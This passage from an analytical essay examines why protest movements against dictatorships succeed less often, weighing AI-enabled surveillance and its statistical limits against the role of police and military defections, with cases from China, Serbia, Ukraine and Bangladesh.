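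Heavy use of digital repression doesn't guarantee a regime's survival. Tunisia's old regime had the third-highest average score for digital repression in the data, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan, and protesters brought it down in 2011. Bashir's regime in Sudan also ranked near the top, and it fell in 2019.

Dictatorships do last longer than they used to. According to Frantz and colleagues, the typical one lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted almost 25 since. But their own figures suggest that this is mostly because soldiers stopped seizing power. Coups ended about a third of the 198 dictatorships that fell before 2001, or more than one a year. Between 2001 and 2017, they ended about 9 percent of those that fell, or one every four or five years. Protests ended 16 percent in the earlier period and 23 percent in the later one. In both periods, that is about one dictatorship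 every two years:

0.16 × 198 / 55 years = 0.58 a year, and 0.23 × 41 / 17 years = 0.55 a year.

Digital tools may have helped prevent coups, since rulers can use them to watch their own officials. But nothing in these figures suggests that protest became less dangerous to dictators as the tools spread. The later period combines the 2000s, when protest was successful, with the 2010s, so the figures could miss a more recent change.

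### Evidence that they caused the fall after 2010

None of these studies measures whether a campaign reached its goal, so none tests the claim that the tools caused campaigns to succeed less often. Beraja and colleagues counted local incidents, Xu counted arrests and spending, Gohdes studied killings in a civil war, and Chen and Zhan measured opinions. Xu also limits the theory to stable dictatorships that don't depend on oil or similar income, and a government facing a serious campaign to remove it may no longer be stable.

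Evidence that the tools reduce protest doesn't show that they lower the success rate of campaigns, either. If surveillance discouraged only weak movements, the campaigns that still began would be stronger on average and should win more often. To lower the success rate, the tools would also have to weaken campaigns after they begin, for example by keeping crowds small or removing leaders.

The measured effects also look too small to explain the whole fall. In the study by Frantz and colleagues, a one-unit rise in digital repression cut the chance of protest from 58 percent to about 53 percent. If success fell in the same proportion, the 65 percent success rate of the 1990s would drop to about 59 percent, far above the 34 percent that Chenoweth reported. The true effect on success could be larger, because losing a few organisers at the start may stop a movement from growing big enough to win,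 but showing this would require data on campaigns.

Digital repression has risen since 2000, which gives the claim some support, but many other things changed gradually over those years. Frantz and colleagues also found that digital repression's effect on whether any protest took place was strongest in the 2000s and slightly weaker later, although its effect on the number of protests grew.

A common objection is that campaigns also became less successful where governments had only crude tools. This is a strong objection to the version of the claim that blames facial recognition and AI. Few governments had such systems in the early 2010s, when the decline steepened. Even China, the leader in the field, had far fewer of them in 2013 than at the end of the decade. Advanced surveillance therefore can't have caused most of the early decline worldwide, even if it makes protest harder now.

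The objection is weaker against the broader claim about digital repression, because crude tools can work too. Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships on average repress more online than their technical capacity would suggest. The governments of Eritrea and Tajikistan, for example, do a lot with simple methods. In Cambodia, after a fraudulent election in 2013, the government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés in one province, set up a team to monitor opponents online and later passed a law giving it control of the telecommunications industry. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also used brute force against protesters, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from the digital measures.

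Neither side has compared how often movements succeed against governments with advanced repression tools, crude ones and almost none. Without that comparison, the objection also rests partly on an assumption, because the worldwide success rate could fall even if movements did as well as ever in the countries with the fewest tools.

Defenders of the repression view can also point out that infiltration and lawsuits need no technology, so a poor government could have learned smart repression as easily as a rich one. That may be true, and it fits Chenoweth's observation that armed and reform movements are also losing more often. But if smart repression means facial recognition in one country, a defamation suit in another and a blocked website in a third, it can explain almost any defeat. The claim can be tested only if researchers specify a particular method and when each government adopted it,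 as Xu and Beraja et al. could do for China.

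## The view that AI surveillance cannot prevent mass unrest

Surveillance is most useful to a ruler if it finds organisers before they act. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI can't do this reliably across a whole population. Jason Anastasopoulos studies public administration at the University of Georgia, and Jie Lian is a researcher at Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab. They accept that AI helps police recognise existing suspects, but doubt that it can pick out future opponents among millions of people whom police have no particular reason to suspect.

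### A choice between two kinds of error

Software that predicts who will cause trouble gives each person a score, and officials must decide how high a score counts as dangerous. Lowering the threshold helps police find more of the real opponents, but it also leads them to punish more innocent people, who may then turn against the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better software can shift it but not remove it.

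The dilemma is worst when real opponents are rare. In their example, police scan a million people, of whom ten are real threats, with a system that is 99 percent accurate. Suppose this means that it flags 99 percent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will probably flag all ten threats, along with about 10,000 innocent people. The share of flags that are right is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.001,

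where *s* is the share of threats that the system flags, *f* is the share of innocent people it flags, and *b* is the share of threats in the population. Only about one flag in a thousand is right. The word "accurate" hides this, since a system that flagged nobody would be right about 999,990 of the million people.

Anastasopoulos and Lian write, "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." They are right about the formula, but processing power can change the numbers that go into it.

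| Who is scanned, and how accurately | Threats flagged | Innocents flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million people, 10 threats, 99% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million people, 10 threats, 99.9% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 million people, 10 threats, 99.999% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 contacts of a known dissident, 10 threats, 99% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 million people, 50,000 ready to protest, 99% | 49,500 | 9,500 | 84% |

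If police could cut false alarms a thousandfold, half the people they flag would be real threats, but that may be impossible. They can reach the same accuracy with the original system by scanning only the contacts of a known dissident, provided the ten threats are among them. Detectives have long worked outwards from known suspects in this way.

The last row is closest to a country on the edge of mass unrest. When 5 percent of people are ready to protest, they are no longer rare, so most flags are correct. The police then have nearly 50,000 people to deal with, and will run out of officers and cells well before they have dealt with everyone they correctly identified. The mathematics of rare events therefore explains why a government might miss the first few organisers, but not why it would fail to stop a crowd once a large minority is willing to join one.

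A government can have officers check each flag before anyone acts on it, but Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the flags to pile up until the system loses the speed that made it attractive. How serious this is depends on how many people the government employs. East Germany had about one spy for every 66 citizens. At that ratio, a population of a million would include about 15,000 spies, more than enough to look into 10,000 flags. A government that bought the software to avoid hiring so many informers would struggle to check them all, especially if the system made new mistakes every week.

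The arithmetic also doesn't show that false alarms cause a backlash, because that depends on how officials respond to each flag. Arresting everyone flagged would give 10,000 innocent people and their families a grievance, but people never find out about a flag if an official just glances at their file and closes it.

### The Health Code and the White Paper protests

Anastasopoulos and Lian take their main example from China's response to the pandemic. Under the Health Code system, each person's phone pass was green, yellow or red, and a change of colour could stop someone from leaving home. Some people went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. They cite a Chinese news report from March 2020 that attributed some of these cases to errors in location data from the phone company China Mobile.

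In 2022 customers of several rural banks in Henan province tried to withdraw their money after a corruption scandal. Local officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. That October, someone hung banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge attacking the "dictator" and the surveillance state. In November, people in several cities protested against lockdowns, many holding up blank sheets of paper so that censors had no words to object to. On 7 December the government announced the largest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests.

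Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", in which a government controls people too tightly, provokes them, and then suddenly relaxes its controls. The White Paper protests show that heavy surveillance didn't stop people in several cities from protesting within days of one another. They are weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma, because the Health Code was meant to predict infection, not dissent. People were angry about the lockdowns, and would have been even if every code had been correct. The Henan officials knew which people they wanted to stop and abused a tool that could stop them, so their case didn't involve a prediction error. Anastasopoulos and Lian also mention economic and administrative strain, so the protests may have been only one cause of the policy reversal.

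They also note that since March 2022 China has required large internet platforms to register their recommendation algorithms and report major changes. They see this as a sign that officials are struggling over how much error to tolerate. But the filings come from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and concern what users see, so they are weak evidence of how the police choose whom to investigate.

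The China Dissent Monitor, a project that counts protests, provides a longer record. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) report in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that the project's figures show public dissent still rising as digital control has deepened. They attribute this to unpaid wages, seized land and demolished homes, which censorship can hide but not remedy. The rise is compatible with the finding by Beraja and colleagues that police facial recognition reduces unrest, because there might have been even more protest without it. The figures do show that surveillance has not ended protest in China. Most of these protests concern local grievances, however, and a government can tolerate thousands of them as long as they remain separate.

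### How repression spoils the data

AI learns to recognise dissent from examples of it. The more a government represses people, the less they reveal for fear of punishment, and the worse its AI becomes at recognising dissent. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) surveyed 523 Chinese social media users and found that 90.4 percent censored themselves at least sometimes, and that self-censorship was more frequent on politically sensitive topics.

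Yang tested the idea with 10 million Chinese social media posts, as Cory Doctorow describes in Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*. The posts came from the start of the pandemic, before platforms such as Weibo had to censor certain discussions of it, so Yang treated them as a record of what people really thought. He then obtained the model that a Chinese social media company used to decide which posts to block, and used it to identify the posts that would be too sensitive today. Next he simulated users who kept such opinions to themselves or pretended to hold others, and trained AI on what remained.

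The AI became less accurate at censorship as the simulated repression increased. It did worst in a simulated crisis, when users stopped hiding their views and wrote things it had never seen in training. Adding more self-censored posts to the training data barely helped. Adding posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, outside the government's control, made the AI considerably more accurate, though still far less accurate than one trained on the full uncensored set. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell concludes that authoritarian governments have a hidden dependence on freer countries for accurate information.

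In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Nathan Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, doubts that foreign posts can fill the gap, because people inside China use puns, code words and cultural references that rarely appear on Western platforms. He advises Chinese people abroad to write plainly so that censors can't collect examples of coded speech. But Yang's results suggest that plain criticism written abroad would prepare a censorship model for a crisis, when people stop speaking in code.

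Yang's experiment supports his argument well for the kind of system he tested. However, he had to decide how his simulated users would hide their opinions, and real people may do it differently. The experiment also measured how well AI spots forbidden posts, rather than how well it finds the people who might organise a protest.

Newer systems also need fewer examples. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that a language model could learn to recognise political dissent from a handful of samples. Today's models are trained on text from all over the world, so an official can tell one to flag criticism of the government, including sarcasm and puns. Censorship affects what such models learn, but a model that repeats propaganda can still recognise an attack on it. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, found that software trained on the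 Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike associated words such as "democracy" with very different adjectives than software trained on Chinese Wikipedia did. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that state media also shape the answers of recent models.

Censorship rules may also make Chinese models awkward to use. In an interview with Rory Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the Stanford professor Jennifer Pan described asking the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about tickets for a section of the Great Wall. The chatbot deleted the whole conversation when Mao Zedong came up. Pan said this kind of censorship is in the application, on top of the model. A police force could therefore presumably run the model without it.

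Some dissent will still surprise the censors. Law cites the blank sheets of paper in 2022 as a sign that the government can be slow to respond to creative protest. But the advantage doesn't last long. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese users joked about it, and Law reports that discussion rose sharply before the censors suppressed it. One person's private message containing the word "immortality" never reached his colleague. A delay of even a day could help a protest that spreads in an evening, but a movement that has to organise for months would constantly need new code words.

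### Movements' own use of AI

Movements can use AI too. In the Journal of Democracy's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026), Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation writes that dissidents can now plan, research and build complex software in hours instead of months, for $10 or $100 instead of $10,000 or $100,000. He says the change began in January 2026 with OpenClaw, free software that lets people run a personal AI agent with a model of their choice. His foundation has set up an "Agent Camp" to teach dissidents how to do this work.

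Gladstein runs programmes that promote these tools, and he offers no measurement of whether they help a movement recruit people, avoid arrest or win. Other evidence is mostly about older technology. Steven Feldstein and Shreya Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, point to young protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh who forced their leaders from office, but credit smartphones and social media. Easy help with logistics could even deepen the problem that Tufekci described. If an agent writes the leaflets and schedules the volunteers overnight, the volunteers don't spend months working together and learning whom they can trust.

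Security is another difficulty. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that activists who use the leading American models must send their data to a company's servers, and that the freely available Chinese models are hard to check for hidden weaknesses. Gladstein reports that by May 2026 an iPhone could run a chatbot without an outside server. Activists who do this keep their data from the company, but not from police who seize the phone.

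Governments also have more money than activists. Anastasopoulos and Lian, who hope AI will help democratic movements, call this imbalance a central obstacle. AI probably makes small groups of activists more productive, but there is no good evidence yet that it has changed which side wins.

### Identifying protesters afterwards

A government that can't predict who will protest may still be able to identify protesters afterwards. In 2019, Moscow's metro surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin after he had demonstrated alone. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court. Some White Paper protesters also faced the police after the crowds had gone home.

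It is much easier to find out what someone has done than to predict what he will do. Officers can't check a prediction about next month, but they can check whether he was in a certain square last Tuesday by looking for his face in camera footage and going through his phone and travel card records. A search through millions of photographs will still produce many false matches if the software is inaccurate. But the officers begin with a known event and a limited number of participants, so each extra piece of evidence quickly narrows the list.

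Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and activists in Moscow painted their faces to confuse facial recognition software. These defences help only people who prepare, and carrying a phone may still reveal a masked protester's identity.

Arrests made after a protest can't stop that protest. They work against a movement that must protest repeatedly, because each round of arrests removes some of its most committed members. But if an uprising ousts the ruler within days, later arrests are little use, since the ruler is no longer in power to order them.

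### Deterrence without accuracy

Fear can keep people at home even when surveillance is poor. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare AI to the panopticon, a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed so that inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. They think governments exaggerate what AI can do and gain a "dictator's dividend" of obedience from people who believe them.

The system in their example would deter people even without exaggeration. An opponent has a 99 percent chance of being flagged, and an innocent person has a 1 percent chance. If police act on every flag, turning against the government raises a person's risk of punishment from 1 to 99 percent, even though 999 of every 1,000 people punished are innocent. If police can follow up only 1,000 of the roughly 10,000 flags, chosen at random, an opponent's risk falls to about 10 percent. That is still about 100 times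 everyone else's risk, which is enough to deter many people. Deterrence depends on this difference in risk, even though so many false flags make the ten opponents hard to find.

Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that fear causes problems for a government later, because people who pretend to be loyal mislead their rulers about how angry they are, and may lose their fear once they see the system fail. They cite research showing that people trust an algorithm less after watching it make mistakes. But that research concerns people who can choose whether to follow an algorithm's advice. Someone who has seen the police arrest the wrong man might conclude that the cameras don't work, or that anyone could be arrested.

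Iran gives this argument some support. After the 2022 protests, the government installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it, and in January 2026 the regime relied on shooting to put down a national uprising. The cameras could identify people but had not frightened them enough to prevent the defiance or the uprising.

A commenter on Farrell's article raised a different doubt about how much misleading information harms rulers. China's Communist Party has ruled since 1949, mostly without good data on public opinion, and the commenter attributed its survival to its cohesive elite and close ties to the army. If that is right, a ruler who misjudges the public's mood may still survive unexpected unrest.

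### Cheaper checking by more capable AI

AI may also remove the bottleneck of human checking. Suppose a second system, also 99 percent accurate, examines the 10,000 innocent people whom the first one flagged. It still flags about 100 of them. A third check leaves about one, along with nearly all of the ten real threats, so about nine in ten of the remaining flags are correct.

This works only if each check uses new evidence and its errors are independent of those in the other checks. Three systems that read the same messages might all wrongly flag a student who jokes about revolution. A check that also used her bank records, her travel and her friends' conversations would have a better chance of clearing her. Human investigators already work like this, but their time is expensive. If an AI agent could investigate a case for $10, an invented price, investigating all 10,000 cases would cost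 $100,000.

Accounts differ on how far governments have automated surveillance. Law describes leaked material on the censorship systems that China exports. In these systems, AI flags suspicious users, and human analysts review the alerts, adjust the sensitivity and decide what to do. Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, write that surveillance systems now make decisions with no human involved. The two accounts may describe different systems. Law thinks it unclear whether AI has cut China's spending on public security, which one Taiwanese study put at 1,331.7 billion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget. That figure predates AI agents, so it is a poor guide to what checking will cost in future.

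Cheaper checking would matter most to governments that never had many informers. Carrozza and colleagues think AI helps these governments more than it helps China, because they can buy abilities that China spent decades building. Feldstein and Joshi make a similar point about the falling cost of running advanced models.

The bottleneck is therefore a limit of present systems, not a result of the mathematics, and so are most of the other obstacles Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. They expect citizens to change their habits faster than the software can learn, but AI that can reason about an unfamiliar code word needs less retraining. They also expect local officials to feed false figures to the leadership. The political scientist Margaret Roberts told Truex that machines could reduce a government's reliance on such officials. Cameras and phone records give the leadership information that no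 local official wrote, although officials may still be able to alter what the system shows, as in Henan.

Even perfect records of what everyone had said and done would not be enough to predict who will protest, because many people don't know in advance themselves. In Chenoweth's example, a person looks out of the window at half past eight and decides based on whether six people have gathered or 6,000. No message she sent that afternoon could reveal her decision, because she hadn't made it yet. The police might still learn that a city is angry and station more officers there, but they wouldn't know who would be in the crowd.

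## Whether police and soldiers still refuse orders

When surveillance fails to stop a crowd from forming, the ruler needs police or soldiers who will attack it. Both explanations of the decline imply that refusals should have become rarer. If movements have weakened, officers face smaller crowds and have less reason to think the ruler will fall. If governments have become better at repression, they have probably also become better at choosing people who will obey.

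### What an officer weighs

Imagine an officer with orders to fire on a crowd. He may have friends or relatives in it. He also has to guess whether the ruler will last, because the winner may punish whoever backed the other side. He refuses when

*pD* < (1 − *p*)*L* + *c*,

where *p* is his estimate of the chance that the ruler survives, *D* is the punishment for refusing if the ruler does survive, *L* is the price of having obeyed if the ruler falls, and *c* is his reluctance to shoot these particular people. Suppose *D* is 10 and *L* is 5 on some arbitrary scale. An officer with no ties to the crowd refuses only if he gives the ruler less than a one-in-three chance. If he thinks his cousin is out there, and *c* is 4, he refuses at anything below 60 percent.

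Research on defection uses much the same reasoning. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, argues that soldiers try not to end up on the losing side, and gives the example of East Germany in 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to help its government against the protests, which sharply lowered *p* in the formula, and large-scale defections followed.

Rulers can protect themselves by making *L* small. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) describes dictators who put relatives and members of their own tribe or ethnic group in command. The next government would probably strip these commanders of their privileges whatever they did, so they gain little by refusing orders, even when the ruler is about to fall. After the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein created a Special Republican Guard under his younger son and recruited it from his own kin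 and loyal Sunni tribes. It helped him survive repeated uprisings in the 1990s. Forces like this may be poor at fighting wars or gathering intelligence, but Chin, Song and Wright point out that shooting unarmed people requires loyalty more than competence.

Refusals can cascade because each one makes refusing less risky for the others. A general can court-martial one captain, but not every captain he has, so *D* falls as more of them refuse. Refusals also make the ruler look weaker, which lowers *p*. Suppose one of ten commanders will refuse on his own, another will refuse if one colleague already has, a third if two have, and so on. All ten will refuse. But if the ruler dismisses the first in time, the other nine will obey, although nothing about them has changed. Small differences in who is in command can therefore produce opposite outcomes, which outsiders will find hard to predict.

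### Belgrade in October 2000

Serbia's police refused orders when Slobodan Milošević tried to stay in power after losing an election. Binnendijk and Marovic (2006) reconstruct how this happened in *Power and persuasion*. Ivan Marovic was a leader of Otpor, the youth movement that campaigned to remove Milošević, so he had unusual access and a stake in how the story is told.

Otpor planned from the start to bring a million people to Belgrade quickly and to make sure that police would not obey an order to shoot them. The government called Otpor's members terrorists. Between May and the election on 24 September, police detained more than 2,000 of them, about 300 at least five times. The interrogations helped Otpor because officers met ordinary young people who talked about elections, and the activists learned the mood in the police stations. This depended on fairly mild treatment by the police,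 who tortured fewer than 1 percent of the detainees.

Milošević falsified the election result. On 29 September about 7,000 miners went on strike at Kolubara, whose coal was essential to Serbia's electricity supply. When hundreds of police arrived on 4 October, the miners called people in nearby towns, who came to defend them. The police ignored orders to disperse the crowd. The opposition had given Milošević until three o'clock on 5 October to concede, and about 800,000 people gathered in Belgrade that day.

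The night before the rally, according to the opposition leader Zoran Đinđić, the interior minister told four or five police commanders, who had thousands of men between them, that they would use firearms and explosives to keep convoys of protesters out of the city. The commanders told the opposition that they would receive these orders but not carry them out. Đinđić did not fully believe them, but he planned as if they meant it.

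Other commanders had said openly that they would not act against protesters, and the government fired them at once. Those who kept quiet were still in their posts when their refusal mattered. Milošević was watching for the first refusal, but he removed only the commanders he could identify, while the willingness to refuse spread privately among the rest. A ruler who could read his commanders' messages might have found these men in time to remove them.

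According to Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth often tells a different version of the story, in which police outside the presidential palace ignored an order to fire and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd. This version is about *c*, while Đinđić's is mostly about *p*. Both may be true of different ranks, since a constable can be thinking about his cousin while his commander is thinking about who will be in office next week.

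The army played a smaller part. The opposition never got a promise from the generals, though troops who moved to the edge of Belgrade made no serious attempt to enter the centre. The army had drafted Marovic in September. By the end of 5 October, all his unit's officers had disappeared, and the soldiers were debating whether to join the protest with or without their weapons. The officers returned in the morning and announced that there was a new government and that the army would stay out of politics. Someone compiling a dataset could reasonably count that unit as disloyal, but the disloyalty came after Milošević had lost.

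Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004, also a response to election fraud, gives clearer evidence that crowds change officers' minds. Opposition organisers had talked to the police for months, but one organiser, Volodymyr Filenko, told Binnendijk that these contacts produced nothing until people filled the streets. Meanwhile, retired officers had won informal promises from mid-ranking soldiers not to use force. When Interior Ministry troops outside Kyiv received orders to mobilise on 28 November, the army's chief of staff threatened to put unarmed soldiers between them and the protesters, and no crackdown followed. If Filenko is right, a movement that can gather only half as many people will also find officers less willing to make promises.

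### How strongly defection goes with success

Chenoweth and Stephan counted only large-scale failures to carry out orders as defections, not individual desertions. They reported that such defections made success 46 times as likely across 94 nonviolent campaigns, and 4.4 times as likely across 234 violent and nonviolent campaigns that met a violent crackdown. They found no significant effect for violent campaigns alone.

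The figure of 46 compares odds, not probabilities. If a campaign without defections had even odds of success, the estimate would put the odds with defections at 46 to 1, raising the probability of success from 50 percent to about 98 percent.

Other figures in the same article put a ceiling on the difference in probability. Of every 100 nonviolent campaigns, 53 succeeded, and 52 percent of the successes involved defections. That makes about 28 victories with defections and 25 without. At most 72 campaigns can have had no defections, so the success rate among them was at least

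25 / 72 = 35 percent.

Even if every campaign with defections won, the success rate of these campaigns would be less than three times that of campaigns without defections. That is still a large difference, larger than the gap between nonviolent and violent campaigns. But nearly half of all nonviolent victories came without the security forces breaking down. Chenoweth and Stephan suggest that officials or other civilians may have withdrawn their support instead, as in many of the revolutions of 1989.

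The bigger difficulty is that the measure includes every defection up to the end of the campaign, so soldiers who changed sides as the president fled count the same as soldiers who forced him to flee. Chenoweth and Stephan acknowledge that they can't establish causation for this reason. If officers defect because they see that a ruler is about to fall, defections will correlate with rulers' falls even where they made no difference. In Belgrade, the police commanders' refusal on 5 October probably changed the outcome, but the disappearance of Marovic's officers did not.

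Michael McFaul, an American political scientist, includes divided security forces among seven features shared by Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004. He compares only cases where the opposition succeeded, so his list can't show how often rulers with divided forces survived.

Researchers also miss refusals that rulers expect, because a president who doubts his army may never send it out. In San Salvador in 1944, commanders chose not to test whether their men would obey. *Divided loyalty* (Margulies and Johnson, 2025) therefore uses daily records of events to study both whether soldiers with close ties to society hold back from violence and whether the ruler, expecting this, deploys them at all.

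### Standing by and changing sides

Scholars have disagreed about whether nonviolence makes defection more likely. Chenoweth and Stephan expected it to but found no significant effect. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, reported that nonviolent tactics were much more likely than violent ones to lead to defection. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, explain part of the disagreement by separating kinds of disloyalty. Nonviolent campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the regime, speak up for the opposition or withdraw their support, while violent campaigns made them more likely to desert or change sides.

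This makes sense because a policeman who faces a peaceful crowd can stay at his post and do nothing, as the Belgrade commanders did, while a soldier under fire from rebels must fight, flee or join them. A dataset that records only when troops switch sides would therefore leave out much of what helps unarmed movements.

Dworschak uses the narrower definition, counting only forces that openly joined the opposition, to study how the organisation of the security forces affects the risk of defection. The study covers 144 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1981 and 2006. Some rulers split their forces into rival units so that no general can seize power alone. Dahl had earlier found that this makes defections more likely, because it causes resentment and makes soldiers harder to monitor. Other governments have several forces because each does a different job, such as fighting wars or controlling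 crowds. Dworschak expected specialised forces to be more confident of winning, and so more loyal.

His model predicts that, in a country with almost no risk of a coup, the yearly risk of a defection during a campaign falls from 76 percent with a single force to 14 percent with a moderately specialised set of forces. That is a 95 percent cut in the odds of a defection. His coefficients imply that the same change would cut the odds by about three quarters in a more typical country. In countries with a high risk of coups, splitting the forces probably makes defection more likely.

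Tunisia's army resented putting down revolts in 1978 and 1984, but it did so without insubordination because it was well funded and a separate Interior Ministry force handled most riot control. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali later kept the army small and poorly funded. The units that defected in 2011 had the least training for large protests. A government that learned from this would give crowd control to well-paid specialists.

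### The claim that refusals have become rarer

In 2025 Chenoweth told Harvard Magazine that defections among rulers' supporters were declining, especially in the security forces. The magazine presents this as more significant than movements' reliance on street protest. Chenoweth attributes the decline to governments having studied cases such as Belgrade. They now purge officers whose loyalty they doubt and train soldiers and police not to sympathize with crowds. Some use mercenaries for the worst violence or get help from abroad. Russia, for example, sent troops to Kazakhstan, Belarus has supplied security advisers to Venezuela, and Saudi Arabia sent forces to Bahrain.

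Each of these methods would affect an officer's decision differently. Training makes him less reluctant to shoot, purges remove the commanders who might refuse first, and foreign troops have no relatives in the crowd. Purges also carry a risk, because officers who fear they are next have less to lose by turning on the ruler.

Harvard Magazine gives no figures for the decline, and the best published data can't yet confirm it. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset that ends just as success rates began to fall steeply. Chenoweth and Kang's dataset continues to 2018 and also records defections, so it could provide a first test.

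Even if the decline in defections is real, it couldn't account for the whole fall in success unless defections matter more than the older data suggest. If there had been no defections in the 2008 data, and every campaign had won as often as those without them, the overall success rate would have dropped from 53 percent to about 35 percent. That 18-point drop is smaller than the 31-point fall from the 1990s to the 2010s. Defections also still happen, as they did in Madagascar in 2025.

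Defections could also have become rarer because movements are weaker. Officers have good reason to obey a ruler they expect to survive, and they are more likely to expect that when crowds are small and recent uprisings elsewhere have failed. Refusals would then have become rarer even if no government had changed how it trains or selects its forces. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to compare how forces reacted to similar crowds in different decades. If soldiers facing a crowd of 2 percent of the population obey more often now than in the 1990s, governments have probably changed their forces. If soldiers refuse as often as before and only the crowds have shrunk, weaker mobilisation explains the decline in refusals, whatever caused it to weaken.

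### Turning other elites

Chenoweth advises movements to look for weaker pillars, particularly business, when the security forces are unlikely to defect. The research behind this advice is a computer simulation by Chenoweth, Hocking and Marks (2022), *A dynamic model of nonviolent resistance strategy*. They placed simulated civilians, activists, police officers and "pillars", who represent members of the political, economic and social elite, on a grid of 40 by 40 squares. Each pillar can see only four squares in any direction, and defects when protesters make up a large enough share of the agents in view. The movement wins when enough pillars have defected.

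They adjusted the model until its results resembled those of 110 real nonviolent campaigns against national governments between 1945 and 2014. Then they changed how the activists moved.

| How activists move | Movement wins, all runs | Movement wins, when at most 0.1% of people protest |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 48% | about 20% |
| To the nearest pillar | 68% | about 50% |
| To the least loyal pillar within reach | 88% | about 85% |

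These strategies made little or no difference once protests grew large enough, because protesters were already near most of the pillars. Getting civilians to protest immediately helped large movements but not small ones.

The simulation shows that where people protest can matter as much as how many protest, but it isn't evidence that real movements could nearly double their success rate. In the model, pillars defect when they see protesters, and the movement wins when pillars defect, so sending activists towards pillars was bound to help. Chenoweth and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated government does nothing to keep its supporters loyal. A real one can offer a wavering banker a contract or threaten him with prison. The simulation's best strategy also requires activists to know who is wavering, and a government with access to everyone's phone is likely to find out before they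 do.

Even so, real cases suggest that the idea is sound. Mongolia's democracy movement won in 1990 with less than 1 percent of the population taking part, and apartheid ended partly because white business owners withdrew their support.

Supporters of a ruler are more likely to leave him if they expect to be safe afterwards, which creates a problem for movements that also want justice. Cebul calls this the "accountability-defections dilemma", according to the Ash Center. The Salvadoran strikers gave up accountability when they promised Martínez safety. Ukraine's opposition instead warned police commanders that they would answer for breaking the law. Such threats probably work best on men who haven't yet killed anyone. Once they have, they face prosecution if the ruler falls, and only an amnesty gives them a reason to stop.

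### Five uprisings since 2021

In the five recent uprisings below, police or soldiers had to choose whether to obey orders. Four of the movements began peacefully but later involved riots, arson or armed resistance, and Iran's also included clashes. Crowd sizes are hard to compare because nobody counted them consistently.

| Uprising | Crowds | Digital measures | People killed | Who refused | Outcome |
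|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, 2021 | Marches and strikes across the country | Facebook blocked; internet cut at night | Over 700 by mid-April | Several thousand individuals, but not whole units | The army kept power; civil war |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Mass marches, ending in the capital | National internet shutdown | Up to 1,400 | The army, at the end | The prime minister fled |
| Nepal, 2025 | Large crowds in the capital | Social media ban, which set off the protests | Over 70 | No open refusal; the army did not fight for the government | The prime minister resigned |
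| Madagascar, 2025 | Thousands in the capital | No known national shutdown | At least 22 | An elite army unit | The president fled; the army took power |
| Iran, January 2026 | Protests across the country | Near-total internet blackout | From about 3,100 to over 30,000 | No known large-scale refusal | The government survived the uprising |

In Myanmar, the army itself seized power on 1 February 2021. Civil servants, doctors and railway workers stopped work in one of the broadest campaigns of noncooperation in recent decades. The army responded with gunfire. Police officers and soldiers who objected mostly deserted alone or in small groups. This may have made the remaining force more reliable, because the people least willing to shoot had left. Much of the opposition then took up arms.

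Bangladesh came closest to the pattern in Belgrade. Police and other forces killed hundreds of people in July 2024, and *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) describes how the killings backfired. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died by mid-August. On the night of 4 August, the army's senior officers decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India the next day. The army chief was related to her by marriage, but that did not keep him loyal.

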